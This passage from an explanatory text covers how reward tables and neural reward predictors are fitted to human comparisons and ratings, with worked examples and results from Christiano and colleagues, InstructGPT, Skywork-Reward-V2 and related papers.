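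## How is a table of rewards filled in from human judgments?

A table's entries mean different things under the regret and summed-reward models, but the arithmetic for filling them in is the same. For simplicity, we assume that people judge by summed reward and that the reward depends only on the state.

Ratings of single states are the easiest judgments to use. If people give state $s$ the ratings $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the squared-error loss for its entry is

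$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \theta_s)^2$$

and the value of $\theta_s$ that minimises it is the average rating. No other entry appears in the sum, so a program can fill in each entry separately. It doesn't need to store the ratings either, because moving the entry $1/N$ of the way towards the $N$th rating keeps it equal to the average so far.

If the ratings scatter around the true reward with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $N$ ratings typically misses it by $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. With a standard deviation of 1, 25 ratings of square C give a typical error of 0.2 and 100 give 0.1, so halving the error takes four times as many ratings. Averaging reduces only the error from scatter. If everyone rates C half a point too high, its entry will be too high by the same amount, however many people rate it.

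### The log of wins over losses

Now suppose that people compare C with the puddle on E 1,000 times and choose C 731 times. Let $\Delta = \theta_C - \theta_E$, and let $P = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ be the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing C. The loss is

$$-731 \log P - 269 \log (1-P)$$

Its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $1000P - 731$, which is zero when $P = 0.731$. In other words, the fit makes the predicted probability equal to the observed share of wins. With $W$ wins and $L$ losses, solving for the gap gives

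$$\hat\Delta = \log\frac{W}{L} = \log\frac{731}{269} \approx 1.0$$

With $n$ comparisons, the typical error in this gap is about $1/\sqrt{nP(1-P)}$, or 0.07 here. As with ratings, it shrinks as one over the square root of the number of judgments, but it also depends on the size of the gap:

| True gap | How often the better state wins | Comparisons needed for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
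| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | about 510 |
| 3 | 95% | about 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 15,000 |

A large gap between two states' rewards is easy to notice but hard to measure, because nearly all the information about its size comes from the few comparisons in which people prefer the worse state. An agent that only has to choose between the two states doesn't need the exact size, but one that adds up rewards over many steps may well need it.

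### Fitting all the entries together

With many states, the program adds up the losses for all the pairs. Let $n(i \succ j)$ be the number of times that people chose state $i$ over state $j$. The total is the cross-entropy loss that Zhu and colleagues use for their bandit tables in *Iterative Data Smoothing*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i \neq j} n(i \succ j)\, \log \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

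Its gradient for a single entry is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} = -\sum_{j} \big[\, n(i \succ j) - n(i,j)\,P_{ij} \,\big]$$

where $n(i,j)$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the table's current probability that $i$ wins. The bracket is the number of actual wins minus the number of predicted wins. A training step therefore raises an entry if its state has won more often than the table predicts, and lowers it if the state has won less often. Training stops when the two numbers agree for every state.

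Suppose the dock, I, beats C in 95 of 100 comparisons, and C beats E in 73 of 100:

| State | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses | Final reward, with C set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (dock) | 95 | 5 | +90 | 2.94 |
| C | 78 | 122 | −44 | 0 |
| E (puddle) | 27 | 73 | −46 | −0.99 |

Zhu and colleagues show that if all entries start equal, the first step moves each one in proportion to its wins minus its losses. After that step, C's entry is almost as low as the puddle's because C lost so often to the dock. Later steps separate the two, since the table learns to predict those losses and they stop lowering C's entry.

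Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that this fit is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck at a suboptimal solution. If people also compared I with E, the three log-ratios would probably not add up exactly, and the fitted rewards would be a compromise among them.

### Segments and visit counts

People usually judge segments, not single states. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe each stretch of behaviour by a vector $x$ that counts how often it visits each table entry. Its total reward is then $\theta^\top x$, and the Bradley-Terry model becomes

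$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta^\top (x_A - x_B)}}$$

Statisticians call this a logistic regression. The inputs are the differences in visit counts, and the coefficients to estimate are the table's entries.

Take a corridor of four cells. In segment A the robot goes from cell 1 to cell 2 and back, and in segment B it goes from cell 3 to cell 2 and back:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
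|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Visits in B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Difference | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If people choose A 88% of the time, then $2(\theta_1 - \theta_3) = \log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$, so the reward for cell 1 is about 1 higher than the reward for cell 3. The visits to cell 2 cancel out and neither segment reaches cell 4, so this comparison provides no information about the rewards for those two cells.

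Comparisons of segments also don't show which cells made a segment better. If people prefer a clip of cells 1 and 2 to a clip of cells 3 and 4, the fit determines only $\theta_1 + \theta_2 - \theta_3 - \theta_4$. If every entry starts at zero, training gives cells 1 and 2 the same reward, even if only cell 1 is good. Showing the same two clips to more people won't correct this, but showing different clips can.

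All of this assumes that the program knows which states the agent visited. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies agents that must use a learned model of the environment to infer their state from noisy observations. Collecting more human comparisons shrinks one part of the paper's error bound, but not another part, which comes from errors in the learned model.

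### What the comparisons leave undetermined

The data determine the difference in reward between two states only if a chain of direct comparisons connects them. If people compare squares within the bottom row of the robot's floor and within the top row, but never across rows, a program could add 50 to every reward in the top row without making the fit any worse. No number of these judgments can therefore show whether the dock is better than C.

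Even when every state is connected, comparisons of equally long segments don't determine the table's zero point, although comparisons of segments with different lengths can. Programmers usually choose the zero point by convention. Zhu and colleagues set one arm's reward to 0, while Shah and colleagues make the entries sum to 0.

When people compare segments, an undetermined gap between two cells' rewards can be harder to spot. Suppose the robot in the corridor never stands still and every clip shows two steps. The only possible clips then show cells 1 and 2, cells 2 and 3, or cells 3 and 4. People can compare all of these, and every cell appears in at least one, yet the gap between cells 1 and 2 stays unknown. Each clip contains one odd cell and one even cell, so adding 10 to the rewards of both odd cells changes no comparison. Clips of three steps solve the problem because 1-2-1 has one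 more visit to cell 1 and one fewer to cell 2 than 2-1-2. In general, the data determine a gap only if it can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the visit-count differences that people have judged.

### When the table converges to the true rewards

With enough suitable comparisons, the fitted table approaches the true one. Zhu and colleagues state this for a bandit with $K$ arms. They set the last arm's reward to 0 and draw the pairs for comparison from a probability distribution $\mu$. For any fixed $\mu$, any true rewards $r^\star$ and any error $\epsilon > 0$,

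$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P\Big(\max_k \big|\hat r_k - r^\star_k\big| \geq \epsilon\Big) = 0$$

so even the worst entry eventually becomes as accurate as anyone could want. Statisticians call this property consistency. The compared pairs must also connect all the arms. The proof relies on a textbook theorem about maximum likelihood, which requires that two different tables never predict the same probabilities for every pair. Here they can't, because the probabilities determine the gaps, and the gaps determine the table once one entry is 0.

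The theorem assumes that the comparison distribution stays fixed as the data grow. A pair that makes up 1% of the comparisons appears about 10 times in 1,000 judgments and 10,000 times in a million, so its log-ratio converges. If the pair's share falls as $1/n$, people compare it about once however large the dataset gets, and its entry may never become accurate. That could easily happen in the usual training loop, since an agent stops visiting some states as it learns. The theorem also assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and it doesn't give the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy.

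### Dueling Posterior Sampling

An agent in a larger task has to decide which behaviour to show people, often without knowing where its actions lead. The algorithm of Novoseller and colleagues, Dueling Posterior Sampling, handles both problems for tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and runs of a fixed length. Its table has one entry for each of the $SA$ pairs of a state and an action. Instead of a single table, the program keeps a probability distribution over possible tables, and another over the possible effects of each action. It then repeats three steps:

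1. Draw two policies. The program draws one reward table and one version of the environment at random from its distributions. It computes the best policy for that combination by working backwards from the last step of a run. A fresh draw gives the other policy.
2. Run and compare. The agent runs each policy once, and a person picks the better run. Let $x$ be the later run's visit counts minus the earlier run's, and let $y$ be ½ if the person prefers the later run and −½ otherwise.
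3. Update both distributions. For the environment, the program counts where each action led. For the rewards, it fits a linear regression of $y$ on $x$ to all the comparisons so far.

The regression replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line, so that the probability of preferring the later run is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta^\top x$. This makes sense only if $\theta^\top x$ stays between −½ and ½, but it gives the fitted table an exact formula:

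$$M = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top, \qquad \hat\theta = M^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i$$

The number $\lambda \geq 1$ shrinks the entries towards 0. The program draws its next tables from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $\beta^2 M^{-1}$, where $\beta$ is a scale factor.

In the corridor, with one entry per cell and $\lambda = 1$, suppose segment A is the later run and the person prefers it to B. Then $x = (2, 0, -2, 0)$ and $y = ½$, and the formula gives $\hat\theta = (0.11, 0, -0.11, 0)$. Leaving $\beta$ aside, the variance of the gap between cells 1 and 3 falls from 2 to 0.22, while cells 2 and 4 keep their original variance of 1. The next draws will therefore mostly have similar gaps between cells 1 and 3, but their rewards for cell 4 will vary widely. When a draw gives cell 4 a high reward, the agent goes there and the person can judge a run that includes it, so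 the algorithm needs no separate rule for exploration.

Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance of drawing the optimal policy tends to 1 as comparisons accumulate. They also bound the regret, which in this setting means the total reward lost over $T$ steps by running the drawn policies instead of the optimal one. It grows at an asymptotic rate of

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

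so the loss per step shrinks towards 0. For nine squares and four moves, this comes to about $30\sqrt{T}$. Under the straight-line model, two runs can differ by at most ½ in total reward, so with ten-step runs the agent can't lose more than 0.05 per step anyway. The formula drops below that trivial limit only after about 360,000 steps, or 18,000 comparisons.

In experiments, the algorithm seems to learn much faster than that. Novoseller and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car, on randomly generated tasks and on RiverSwim, a six-state task in which a small reward nearby distracts from a larger one further away. It clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with an algorithm that received the true reward at every step. But a program generated all the preferences from the hidden rewards, so the tests don't show how well the algorithm learns from real people's preferences.

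Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, object that a purely asymptotic rate may take a number of steps exponential in the run length to apply. Their own method starts at the last step of a run and works backwards. At each state it holds a tournament between the actions: the agent takes an action, follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and a person compares the resulting runs. This finds good actions without filling in a reward table at all. If no policy's expected return exceeds 1, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes on the order of

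$$\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run. No method can always succeed with fewer than the order of $SA/\varepsilon^2$. Both formulas grow in proportion to $SA$, which is the number of entries a reward table would have.

These are worst-case numbers. For a 4 by 4 grid with six moves per run and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the upper formula gives 108,000 before constants. In a simulation on such a grid, Xu and colleagues allowed each method only 30 to 120 runs. With nearly error-free comparisons, their method almost always found the optimal policy. Dueling Posterior Sampling did worse, although its designers built it to limit losses during learning rather than to find the best policy from few runs.

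### How the number of judgments grows with the table

Shah and colleagues showed that when single states are compared and the comparisons are well spread, the total squared error of the table is proportional to $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of states and $n$ is the number of comparisons. No other choice of pairs improves on this by more than a constant factor. The average squared error per entry is then proportional to $d/n$, so a table with twice as many entries needs twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Ratings follow the same rule, because $n$ ratings shared among $d$ states give each state $n/d$ ratings. Whether ratings or comparisons work better therefore depends on how noisy each judgment is, not on the size of the table.

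It matters a great deal which pairs people compare. Suppose all the states have nearly equal rewards and every chosen pair gets 100 comparisons. One plan compares every state with a single reference state, and the other lines the states up and compares only neighbours:

| | 9 states | 400 states |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons under either plan | 800 | 39,900 |
| Reference plan: typical error in the gap between two other states | 0.28 | 0.28 |
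| Neighbour plan: typical error in the gap between the two ends | 0.57 | 4.0 |

Under the neighbour plan, estimating the difference between the two ends means adding up 399 estimated gaps, along with their errors. Shah and colleagues prove that the plan's total squared error in the worst case grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$. The same lower bound applies when only one compared pair connects two large groups of states, such as two rooms that people compare only across the doorway.

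With segments, a program can't pick just any pair of states, because it can only show things that the agent has done. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent explore before anyone judges anything. Their program then repeatedly picks the two policies whose expected visit counts differ in the way that the pairs chosen so far cover least. After comparing A and B in the corridor, for instance, it would look for runs that differ in their visits to cells 2 and 4. People judge the whole batch at the end, so nobody has to wait for the agent. Leaving out factors such as run length, the number of judgments needed is on the order of

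$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries and $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/(P(1-P))$ for any pair of runs. This grows with the square of the table's size, while the bound of Xu and colleagues grows only in proportion to it. The formula of Zhan and colleagues covers every linear predictor, so the extra factor of $d$ may not be necessary for tables.

The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little can be learned from people's answers when one run is obviously better. It is 4 when the runs have equal reward, about 150 when their rewards differ by 5 and about 22,000 when they differ by 10. According to *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), $\kappa$ also appears in the regret bound that Pacchiano and colleagues proved for tabular tasks in 2021, which grows as $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$. Zhan and colleagues show that having people compare single actions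 by their advantage can make $\kappa$ much smaller, since one bad action usually reduces the reward by less than the difference between a good run and a terrible one.

Accuracy on the compared segments is easier to achieve than accuracy on every entry. In earlier work on linear predictors, Zhu and colleagues show that the typical error in the predicted gap between compared segments shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$. This average error can be small even when the error is large for an entry that the comparisons hardly involve.

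Longer runs also require more judgments. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, consider a fixed dataset in which each run of $H$ steps has one noisy rating of its total reward. They prove that a learner may need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs, and give an algorithm that achieves this when the data cover the best policy well. The known lower bound with a reward for every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so 20-step runs would need about 20 times as many runs when only the total is rated. The leading dependence on $H$ is the same when the judgments are comparisons of whole runs. The difficult case in their proof is a chain with two actions at each step and no randomness in where they lead, so the extra runs are needed entirely because $H$ rewards are combined into one number.

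A learner can need far more labelled runs if people call a run good only when every step succeeds, rather than adding up rewards. Ren and Xie prove that the number needed may then double with every extra step. For 20 steps, under their bound, the learner needs at least 262,144 labelled runs before the expected shortfall in the success rate can fall below one in eight. Nearly every run in such a dataset is a failure, and the label doesn't show which step went wrong.

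## How is a neural network trained to predict reward from human judgments?

Engineers can fit a neural network to human comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss they use for a table, but the loss is not convex in the network's weights, so different random starting weights can lead to different predictors. A large enough network can also memorise the judgments, including the mistakes, and still predict new judgments badly. Much of the method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 is designed to prevent this.

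### The 2017 method

The network takes one timestep at a time (for Atari, a stack of four frames) and outputs a predicted reward. A program adds up the outputs over each clip and puts the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. This gives $\hat P$, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1. The loss for one comparison is

$$-\mu \log \hat P - (1-\mu)\log(1-\hat P)$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose clip 1, 0 if they chose clip 2, and ½ if they called it a tie. A tie therefore pulls the two totals together.

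People sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the answer. The plain formula makes such slips almost impossible when one clip is much better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random:

$$\hat P' = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

Suppose the predictor gives one clip a total reward 10 points higher than the other's, and the person picks the lower-scored clip. Under the plain formula, the loss is 10, and training on that answer pushes the two totals together with close to the maximum strength. With the adjustment, the loss is 3 and the push is less than a thousandth as strong. This reduces the harm from a single mistaken answer, but also makes the predictor slow to learn from a correct answer that contradicts a confident, wrong prediction.

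The adjustment also makes large gaps in reward harder to measure. If the dock beats square C in 95 of 100 comparisons, the fit without the adjustment puts the dock's reward 2.94 above C's. With the adjustment, random answers account for all five losses, so increasing the gap always improves the fit.

Training therefore needs a way to stop the network's weights from growing. Christiano and colleagues added a penalty on the squared weights, called $\ell_2$ regularisation. For each network they held out a fraction $1/e$ of the comparisons, about 37%, and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on these between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. A higher ratio suggests that the network is memorising and needs a stronger penalty, while a lower one suggests that the penalty is stronger than necessary. For Atari they also used dropout, which switches off units at random during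 training.

Three networks were trained to predict reward, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. The samples were drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. Each network's outputs were rescaled to the same mean and spread, and the agent trained on the average of the rescaled outputs.

The predicted rewards had a mean of zero by convention, which could have caused problems in tasks that end early, like the cleaning robot's. But Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings, so the simulation continued after a robot fell over, and an Atari agent got no signal when it lost a life. They did this because the end of a run gives away information about the task. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen, since a network could have learned to read it.

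The program also used the three networks to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each network predict which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, if the networks gave clip 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being preferred, the program would choose that pair over one for which all three gave 0.5. The average is the same for both pairs, but all three networks predict that the clips in the second pair are about equally good.

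People gave labels quickly at first and more slowly later. For Atari, the rate after $T$ frames was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

so it had halved after 5 million frames and dropped to a tenth after 45 million. To give new labels enough weight, the program trained the Atari networks only on the latest 3,000. It looped over them continuously, at about one label for every ten timesteps of play, which means that it used each label about 900 times on average.

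Contractors who judged Atari clips first played the game for five minutes. They were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen", to consider only what they saw in it, and not to worry about how the agent had got there. This is close to asking which clip has the higher summed reward. Since the wording of a question can change how people judge, the instructions may have led the contractors to judge more in the way the researchers' model assumed.

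### What the labels achieved

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 comparisons that a program made using the true reward did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it included reward for behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

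Atari was harder. Agents trained on a program's comparisons did about as well as those trained on the score in some games but not in others:

| Games | Result with simulated comparisons |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | As good or nearly as good as training on the score, even with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Nearly as good in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never as good, though the agents improved a lot |
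| Enduro | Hard to learn from the comparisons and from the score |

With 5,500 comparisons from people, the results in most games were similar to those with simulated comparisons or slightly worse. A set of human labels often worked about as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. Contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked at uneven hours, so too many labels could come from one narrow part of the game. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each game had only one run with human labels, so small differences are weak evidence.

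In two tasks, people did better than the program. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent rarely passes another car by accident, so it can learn little from the score. Human labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their judgments beat the one trained on the score. Their judgments look more like regret than summed reward, since catching up with a car earns nothing in itself. With Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, people were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped more than the hand-written reward's bonus for staying upright.

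The method was meant for tasks without a known reward, and the researchers taught three of these themselves. They used 900 comparisons to teach the backflip, 800 to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. Changes in the background confused the Enduro agent. These tasks have no true reward to check the results against, so the only evidence that the training worked is the videos.

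### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues tested the method with parts removed one at a time, using simulated comparisons. Choosing pairs by how much the networks disagreed had mixed results, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Disagreement shows where the networks are uncertain, but a better prediction there won't necessarily help the agent. The researchers would have preferred to choose each question by how useful its answer was expected to be, which is much harder to compute. Collecting all the labels at the start worked badly, and in Pong it led to endless rallies.

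Clips worked much better than single frames on the robot tasks. Longer clips improved the predictor more per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to understand what was happening, so very short clips weren't much faster to judge. For longer clips, the judging time grew in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose roughly the shortest length at which the time began to grow proportionally.

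They also tested scores against comparisons. Instead of choosing between two clips, the program gave the true total reward of each clip, and the networks learned to predict it by minimizing squared error. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though an exact total contains more information. The rewards varied greatly in size, which made totals hard to predict but affected comparisons much less. In the Atari experiments, where the program clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, neither method was consistently better. The result is therefore evidence against fitting raw numbers on an uneven scale more than against ratings in general. White and colleagues later avoided that problem by using a few broad rating classes.

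### From game screens to written answers

A language model turns each token of a text into a vector, and its last layer turns the final vector into a score for every token that could come next. To make a reward predictor, engineers remove that layer and put in one with a single output. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, gives this as the default design. In symbols,

$$\hat r(x, y) = w^\top h(x, y) + b$$

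where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $h(x,y)$ is the vector at the answer's last token, and $w$ and $b$ are new parameters. Training usually changes the rest of the model too. The loss is the same as for clips, with the scores of the two answers in place of the clips' totals. Since each answer gets a single score, training doesn't have to work out which timestep deserved the credit.

An early version came from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They started from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, of which only the new output layer, with about 1,300 weights, began at random. Labellers picked the best of four texts, so they had to read each prompt only once. The loss was the negative logarithm of

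$$\frac{e^{\hat r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{\hat r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

where $y_b$ is the text they picked. With 5,000 such choices, the researchers trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

Summarization used 60,000 human choices and worked less well. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers seem to have used it as a quick check for accuracy, so the predictor may have learned to reward copying. The labels were also noisy. When choosing the best of four summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labellers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

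For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors, tested and trained them, and had them rank between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The reward predictor had 6 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter predictor could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable.

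These labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the predictor had learned the tastes of particular people by splitting the labellers into five groups and training it on labels from four groups at a time. The predictor matched about 70% to 72% of human choices, almost as often as the labellers matched each other, whether or not it had trained on that group's labels. However, the held-out labellers had all passed the same screening test as the others.

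### A full ranking or many pairs?

A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The InstructGPT data therefore contained between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers removed ties. These pairs aren't independent, because each answer appears in $K-1$ of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the predictor overfitted within a single pass, in which it trained on the same answer up to eight times. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step and averaging their losses. This was also faster, because the model processed each answer only once.

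Zhu and colleagues compare this with fitting the ranking as a whole. Their version uses the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward of the answer in place $k$. With two answers, the product reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The best-of-four loss of Ziegler and colleagues uses only the first factor of the product.

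Suppose three answers have equal rewards. The Plackett-Luce model gives each of the six possible rankings a probability of 1/6. Splitting the ranking into three separate pairs gives each ranking a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8, so the six add up to 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the probability of cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can contain. Splitting therefore treats the pairs as independent evidence, although in a ranking the result for each pair is partly determined by the others.

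Zhu and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors, splitting rankings into pairs and fitting full rankings both converge to the true rewards. Splitting works because, under the Plackett-Luce model, the result of any single pair still follows the Bradley-Terry formula. But fitting the full ranking uses the data more efficiently, so its error is smaller once there is enough data. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings of answers described by three random features, the full-ranking method had the smaller error as the data grew, and its advantage was larger with nine answers than with four. The proven error bound for limited data is better for splitting, because the bound for full rankings grows with $K^2$, but Zhu and colleagues think this comes from a loose proof.

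That advantage depends on people ranking answers in the way the model assumes, which was not a concern in the simulations. Pairs are also convenient because a tied pair is easy to drop, while a ranking with ties doesn't fit the formula above. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. Lambert names the Starling models as an example of training on full rankings, but pairs are still the usual choice.

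### Why a few thousand labels can be enough

In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, each continuation was 24 tokens long and the vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so each prompt had about $10^{113}$ possible continuations. Five thousand human choices could cover only a tiny fraction of these, yet using 20,000 produced no clear improvement. People preferred the model trained on more labels only 52% or 53% of the time.

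A few labels were enough because the language model had already learned a lot from ordinary text. Representing whether a story's mood is cheerful or gloomy helps the model predict the next word. If the vector $h(x,y)$ already contains that information, a few labels can show that people prefer the cheerful direction, and the predictor then gives higher reward to every text whose vector points that way. Ziegler and colleagues make a similar suggestion, citing earlier work in which a language model learned to classify sentiment from very few examples. This is consistent with the theory for linear predictors, where the typical error on compared pairs depends on the number of features and not on the number of possible answers.

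In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran each answer through Google's Gemma 2B without training the model further, stored the resulting vector of 2,048 numbers, and trained a small network on these vectors. The network had fewer than 600,000 parameters and took 28 seconds on ordinary processors to learn from 10,000 comparisons. Training a version of Gemma 2B itself took 79 minutes on a graphics processor.

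The researchers varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 45%. When labels were few or very noisy, the small network did at least as well as the trained Gemma model. As labels became more plentiful and accurate, the small network still kept up on prompts about avoiding harm, but the trained model pulled ahead on prompts about being helpful. This suggests that the stored vectors contained most of the information needed to judge harm, but that judging helpfulness required features that Gemma had to learn from the labels. However, the labels came from a larger reward model, whose preferences may be easier to learn than people's.

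Pretraining can't make up for a poor choice of starting model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward predictors from several language models and found that even closely related models gave different results. They also found that a policy can turn out much worse if its reward predictor comes from a different line of models, even if the predictor scores very well on tests.

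### Why training often stopped after one pass

The Atari networks trained on each label about 900 times, but language-model reward predictors usually train on each label once. Lambert calls this single pass through the data, or epoch, the most common practice. Ziegler and colleagues stopped after one epoch to avoid overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues found that further epochs quickly raised the loss on held-out comparisons, while changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference.

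The size of the network is part of the reason. The Atari network had about 65,000 parameters, started with random weights, and was trained with a penalty that increased whenever it began to memorise its training data. The InstructGPT predictor had about 180,000 parameters per training prompt and could already distinguish one text from another before this training.

During the first pass through the data, every comparison is new, so the network can lower its loss only by learning something that applies to other comparisons. From the second pass on, it can also lower its loss by memorizing labellers' individual choices. The Bradley-Terry loss makes this worse because it never quite reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the predicted rewards of the two options in a memorized comparison, even if another labeller would have chosen the other option. Labellers disagree on more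 than a quarter of comparisons, so there are many such pairs.

Malik and colleagues found, however, that training for more than one epoch can help. Their benchmark mostly checks whether a predictor scores the correct answer highest of four. An overconfident predictor can do well on this and still have a poor loss on held-out comparisons, which may explain why the two findings differ. Similarly, when Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to imitate answers written by people, its held-out loss got worse after one epoch, but people preferred the results of longer training.

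An overconfident predictor that ranks answers well is good enough for picking the best of several answers. But it could mislead an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because the agent also responds to the size of the differences between predicted rewards.

### Millions of pairs, mostly without human labellers

By 2025, the largest public datasets were far too big for people to label by hand. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained eight predictors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Language models had produced many of the original labels, so the researchers worked in two stages to find out which ones to trust.

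In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, which the researchers call gold. Language models labelled a larger set, called silver. The program then went through eight rounds of the following steps:

1. It trained a predictor on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, it looked for similar pairs that nobody had checked. If the predictor had picked the wrong answer, the program fetched up to eight. If the predictor had given the right answer a probability of $p$, the program fetched $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 led to four new pairs and 0.9 to only one.
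3. Several language models judged the fetched pairs and combined their votes. Each prompt included similar gold pairs with their human labels as examples.

Like the disagreement rule of 2017, this method directs new labels to where the predictor is weak, but it finds those areas using errors on human-checked pairs instead of disagreement among networks.

The second stage involved no people. A pair could stay if its recorded winner agreed with a predictor trained only on human-checked pairs, and also with either the language models or the main predictor. The first stage produced about a million pairs, including the silver ones, so the project's annotators checked at most about 4% of the final 26 million.

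That small share seems to have mattered a lot. Liu and colleagues tested it in a single round, starting with a predictor trained on their initial data and measuring its average score on several benchmarks. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using them without examples.

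A further test shows what the human checks consisted of:

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new pairs (starting predictor) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

When people simply read two answers and picked one, they added only 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference that the choice of pairs alone could make. Most of the benefit came when people had to look up facts and have code run before deciding. Language models wrote the task descriptions and helped with the checks but weren't allowed to make the decision. So it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from human judgment and how much from careful checking.

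In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting predictor. An 8-billion-parameter predictor trained on only 290,000 checked pairs, less than 2% of that version, beat the best earlier public predictor, which had 70 billion parameters. Many of the rejected pairs had the winner and loser reversed, since swapping the two and adding the pairs back raised scores further.

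The loss has hardly changed. Liu and colleagues used the plain Bradley-Terry loss and found that modified losses gave worse results on average when they compared predictors built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. According to Lambert, Meta required a larger gap between two answers' scores for its Llama 2 models when people had expressed a stronger preference, but dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

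### Predictors that reason before they score

Another approach leaves the language model's last layer in place. Developers give the model a prompt that describes what makes a good answer, and have it compare two answers or grade one. The model writes its reasoning and then a verdict, which a program converts into a reward or a label. Researchers call this a generative reward model, or an LLM judge if the model has not been specially trained for the task. Developers can start without human comparisons, although they can use them to train the model.

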